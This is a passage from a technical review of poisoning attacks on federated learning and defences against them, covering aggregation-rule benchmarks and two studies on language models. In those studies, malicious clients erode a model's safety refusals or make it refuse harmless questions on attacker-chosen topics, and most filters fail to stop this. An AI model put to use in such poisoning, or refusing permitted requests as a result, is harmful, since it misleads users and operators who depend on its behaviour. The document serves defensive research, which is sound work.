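Allouah and colleagues ran their MNIST test with 17 clients, 4 of them Byzantine. They randomly skewed each client's mix of digits, so most clients had many examples of a few digits and hardly any of the rest. They trained a small convolutional network for 800 steps with momentum. The attacks included shifting updates slightly within the benign spread, reversing updates, training on altered labels and imitating a benign client. The table gives each rule's lowest accuracy across the five attacks, averaged over five runs. Plain averaging without attackers reached 98%.

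| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |

For the first three rules, mixing gave the best result under every attack. For the geometric median, it raised the lowest accuracy but reduced accuracy from 92% to 81% under the attack that stays within the benign spread.

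Even when the Byzantine clients did nothing but train on altered labels, accuracy was only 13% for Krum, 33% for the median and 37% for the trimmed mean. With mixing, all four rules reached 93% to 95%. Most of the failure therefore came from how these rules treat clients with unusual data rather than from the strength of the attack.

These figures make every method look better than it may be in practice, because each is the highest accuracy reached at any point in training. A model could reach 79% and then deteriorate, and a server without test data wouldn't know when to stop training. The comparison also leaves out plain averaging under attack, so it doesn't show how much the weaker rules improved on having no defence.

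The CIFAR-10 tests used a lower share of Byzantine clients, 2 out of 17. When clients' data differed moderately, bucketing followed by either median ended near 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing, under the attack that stays within the benign spread, while mixing did far better. With more similar data, bucketing followed by the geometric median still barely reached 30%. Altered labels did little harm to any method, and with similar data the rules that used mixing learned almost as fast as averaging did when there were no attackers.

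Bucketing probably failed at such a small share of attackers because the attackers could contaminate a third or more of the buckets, although they made up only 12% of the clients. In this setting, bucketing followed by the coordinate-wise median was exactly equivalent to bucketing followed by the trimmed mean. With 17 clients and 2 attackers, this equivalence requires buckets of at least three clients.

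Allouah and colleagues used optimised versions of two of the five attacks. They don't say in the main text whether the optimisation took the server's rule into account. The other three attacks don't depend on the rule, so 79% is an upper limit on what the best method would achieve against colluders who had studied that method.

### No rule wins everywhere

Yue and colleagues compared six defences under five attacks. Thirty clients took part in every round, and up to 40% of them were malicious. The models were trained on pictures of clothing, on CIFAR-10 and on motion data from the phones of 30 volunteers. No defence was best in every test. Centred clipping and two filters, one of which detects outliers along the direction of greatest variance, sometimes did worse than the median or trimmed mean. Krum, which did badly in the digit test, was the best single rule on the clothing pictures under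 one attack when 40% of clients were malicious.

One remedy is to run all the defences in every round and keep the result that does best on a small trusted dataset. With 100 trusted examples, this hybrid had the highest average accuracy across attacks and avoided the collapses that each single rule suffered. With ten examples, it sometimes did worse than choosing a defence at random, and with 1,000 it did only slightly better than with 100. On CIFAR-10, the hybrid took 1.2 seconds per aggregation, compared with 0.3 for Krum. Like other checks on ordinary data, it can't be expected to stop backdoors.

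The attackers in this comparison had a lot of information but didn't adapt fully to the server's rule. Four of the five attacks used the benign clients' updates. Yue and colleagues define such attackers as also knowing the rule, but the attacks they describe are built from the benign updates rather than designed for a particular rule. The server also had an advantage, because each defence's results come from the settings that gave it the highest accuracy.

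After the hybrid survived five attacks, its designers used what they had learned to create a sixth, which reduced accuracy by a further 8–10% compared with the earlier ones, even under the hybrid. A good result against a fixed list of attacks therefore doesn't guarantee that a defence will withstand new ones.

### How large a share is realistic?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that deployed systems face far smaller shares of malicious clients than papers assume, and that simple defences often suffice against them. A calculation with clipping makes this plausible. If an attacker controls 1,000 of a million phones and the server samples 1,000 phones per round, each round contains one malicious update on average. If clipping limits each update's length to S, that update can shift the average by at most 0.002S, compared with 0.4S for 4 colluders among 20 clients.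 Even in a direction that benign data don't constrain, the attacker would move the model by about S over 1,000 rounds, compared with 200S for the 4 colluders.

The argument is much weaker for small federations, where one compromised hospital among ten is 10% of the clients, and for systems in which attackers can easily register fake accounts. It is also weaker for backdoors than for attacks on overall accuracy, since Zhang and colleagues planted a lasting backdoor with 150 of 300,000 updates despite a lenient limit on update length.

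Later work by Yue and colleagues partly supports both sides. They accept that attacks which assume the attacker knows a lot may have led researchers to overstate the danger. They also found that the median sometimes beats newer methods, which fits the case for simple defences. But no simple rule held up against all five attacks, and they warn against treating existing defences as secure.

The evidence supports Shejwalkar and colleagues fairly well for untargeted attacks on large phone systems that clip updates. It offers little reassurance to a group of ten or twenty institutions, the scale at which researchers have tested federated training of language models.

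### Safety scores of jointly fine-tuned language models

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two language models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with ten clients. Each client held 500 examples and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights. Benign clients trained on ordinary chat logs, while malicious clients trained on examples of harmful answers. In each of 100 rounds, the server sampled three clients and averaged their adapter updates.

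The table gives safety scores on a standard set of harmful requests for one of the four pairs of benign and malicious datasets. A higher score means safer answers. Each model's first score comes from matching patterns in the text, and its second comes from a language model judge.

| Benign to malicious clients | Llama, patterns | Llama, judge | Qwen, patterns | Qwen, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
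| 10:0 | 91 | 76 | 98 | 96 |
| 8:2 | 61 | 21 | 78 | 67 |
| 7:3 | 52 | 15 | 61 | 44 |
| 6:4 | 43 | 7 | 55 | 40 |
| 5:5 | 46 | 8 | 39 | 24 |

In seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset pair, the first two malicious clients caused a disproportionate amount of the damage that five caused. If harm grew in proportion to the malicious share of clients, two would cause 40% of that damage. By the judge's scores, they caused 81% to 96% of it for Llama and 41% to 79% for Qwen, with only the 41% case close to proportional.

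Part of this is a floor effect, since a score that has fallen to 7 can't fall much further. Another explanation comes from the quadratic model of dilution. There, a 20% share moves the trained model 40% as far as a 50% share does if the benign and malicious losses have equal curvature, and 88% as far if the benign curvature is a twentieth of the malicious one. Ordinary chat logs probably contain few harmful requests, so benign updates would do little to pull the model back. However, a safety score doesn't measure how far the model has moved, and the experiment tested no share between zero and 20%, where most of Llama's decline took place.

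Malicious clients did not lower the models' scores on a benchmark of ordinary conversation. Qwen scored 5.1 with no malicious clients and 5.2 with five, and Llama's score rose from 2.7 to 3.3. An operator who tested only for helpfulness would therefore not have noticed a problem.

### Filtering adapter updates

At a ratio of 7:3, Tao and colleagues tested seven older defences, including MultiKrum, the trimmed mean and FoolsGold. On the datasets in the table, the judge's score for Llama was between 11 and 21 with these defences, compared with 15 for plain averaging. For Qwen it was between 43 and 67, compared with 44. The best older defence recovered nearly half of the safety Qwen had lost, but less than a tenth of what Llama had lost.

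The test was hard for any aggregation rule. When the server samples three of ten clients and three of the ten are malicious, at least two of the sampled clients are malicious in 18% of rounds. No rule that relies on a benign majority can work in those rounds. The results are therefore poor evidence of how the same rules would perform if all ten clients took part.

*Safe-FedLLM* replaces the comparison between clients with a filter trained in advance. The server first collects labelled examples of benign and malicious adapter updates and fits a simple linear classifier to them. It rescales each example to the same length, so the classifier uses only the update's direction. During training, the server gives less weight to clients whose updates look malicious and skips a round if nearly all of them do. The filter comes in three versions:

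- The step-level version classifies the adapter after every local training step.
- The client-level version classifies only the final update.
- The shadow-level version has each client train a second adapter that serves only for detection.

With three malicious clients, all three versions restored most of Llama's safety, with scores from the judge of 76, 66 and 77 in the order of the list. For Qwen, the shadow-level version scored 97, as high as without any attack, but the other two scored only 58 and 57, below several of the older defences. Those two versions did better on the other datasets.

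On Llama, the shadow-level version missed fewer than 1% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of benign ones at every ratio up to 5:5. The step-level and client-level versions wrongly flagged up to 18% and 17% of benign updates, respectively. They also became less precise as the shared model changed, so the server stopped revising their classifications after 20 rounds. The shadow-level version avoids this problem but needs 41 gigabytes of memory instead of 21.

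Perfect detection didn't always restore the original score. In one test with five malicious clients, the shadow-level version identified every update correctly, but the judge's score for Llama was 37, compared with 53 when all ten clients were benign. The gap may come from having half as much benign data.

The attackers in these tests didn't try to evade the filter. Their attacks also resembled the classifier's training data, which contained different examples from the same sources of harmful text. The shadow-level version is also weak against Byzantine clients because it relies on each client to train the second adapter honestly. Its detection rates apply to clients that poison their data but otherwise follow instructions. Every client must also start from the same random adapter values as the classifier's training examples, and a new base model may need a new classifier.

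### Induced refusals

Malicious clients can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, measured how often a jointly fine-tuned Llama2-7B refused questions about topics the attackers had chosen. When 10% of clients were malicious, the model refused an average of 59% or 66% of these questions across four topics, depending on the version of the attack. It refused fewer than 10% of questions on other topics.

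When Al Mamun and colleagues made two of ten clients malicious, the model refused 95% or 98% of questions about one political party. They then tested four defences, including MultiKrum, and the model still refused 91% to 97% of them. No defence lowered the rate by more than four percentage points. They apparently didn't tailor the attack to each defence, so an attacker who knew which defence was in use might do at least as well.

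One client in ten was enough to make the model refuse most questions on the chosen topics. The results at the two shares can't be joined into a single curve, because one is an average over four topics and the other covers only one topic. But the average can't grow in proportion to the share, since doubling 59% would give more than 100%.

With MultiKrum in place, the malicious updates were on average closer to the previous round's shared model than the benign updates were, so a rule that rejects distant updates had no basis for excluding them.
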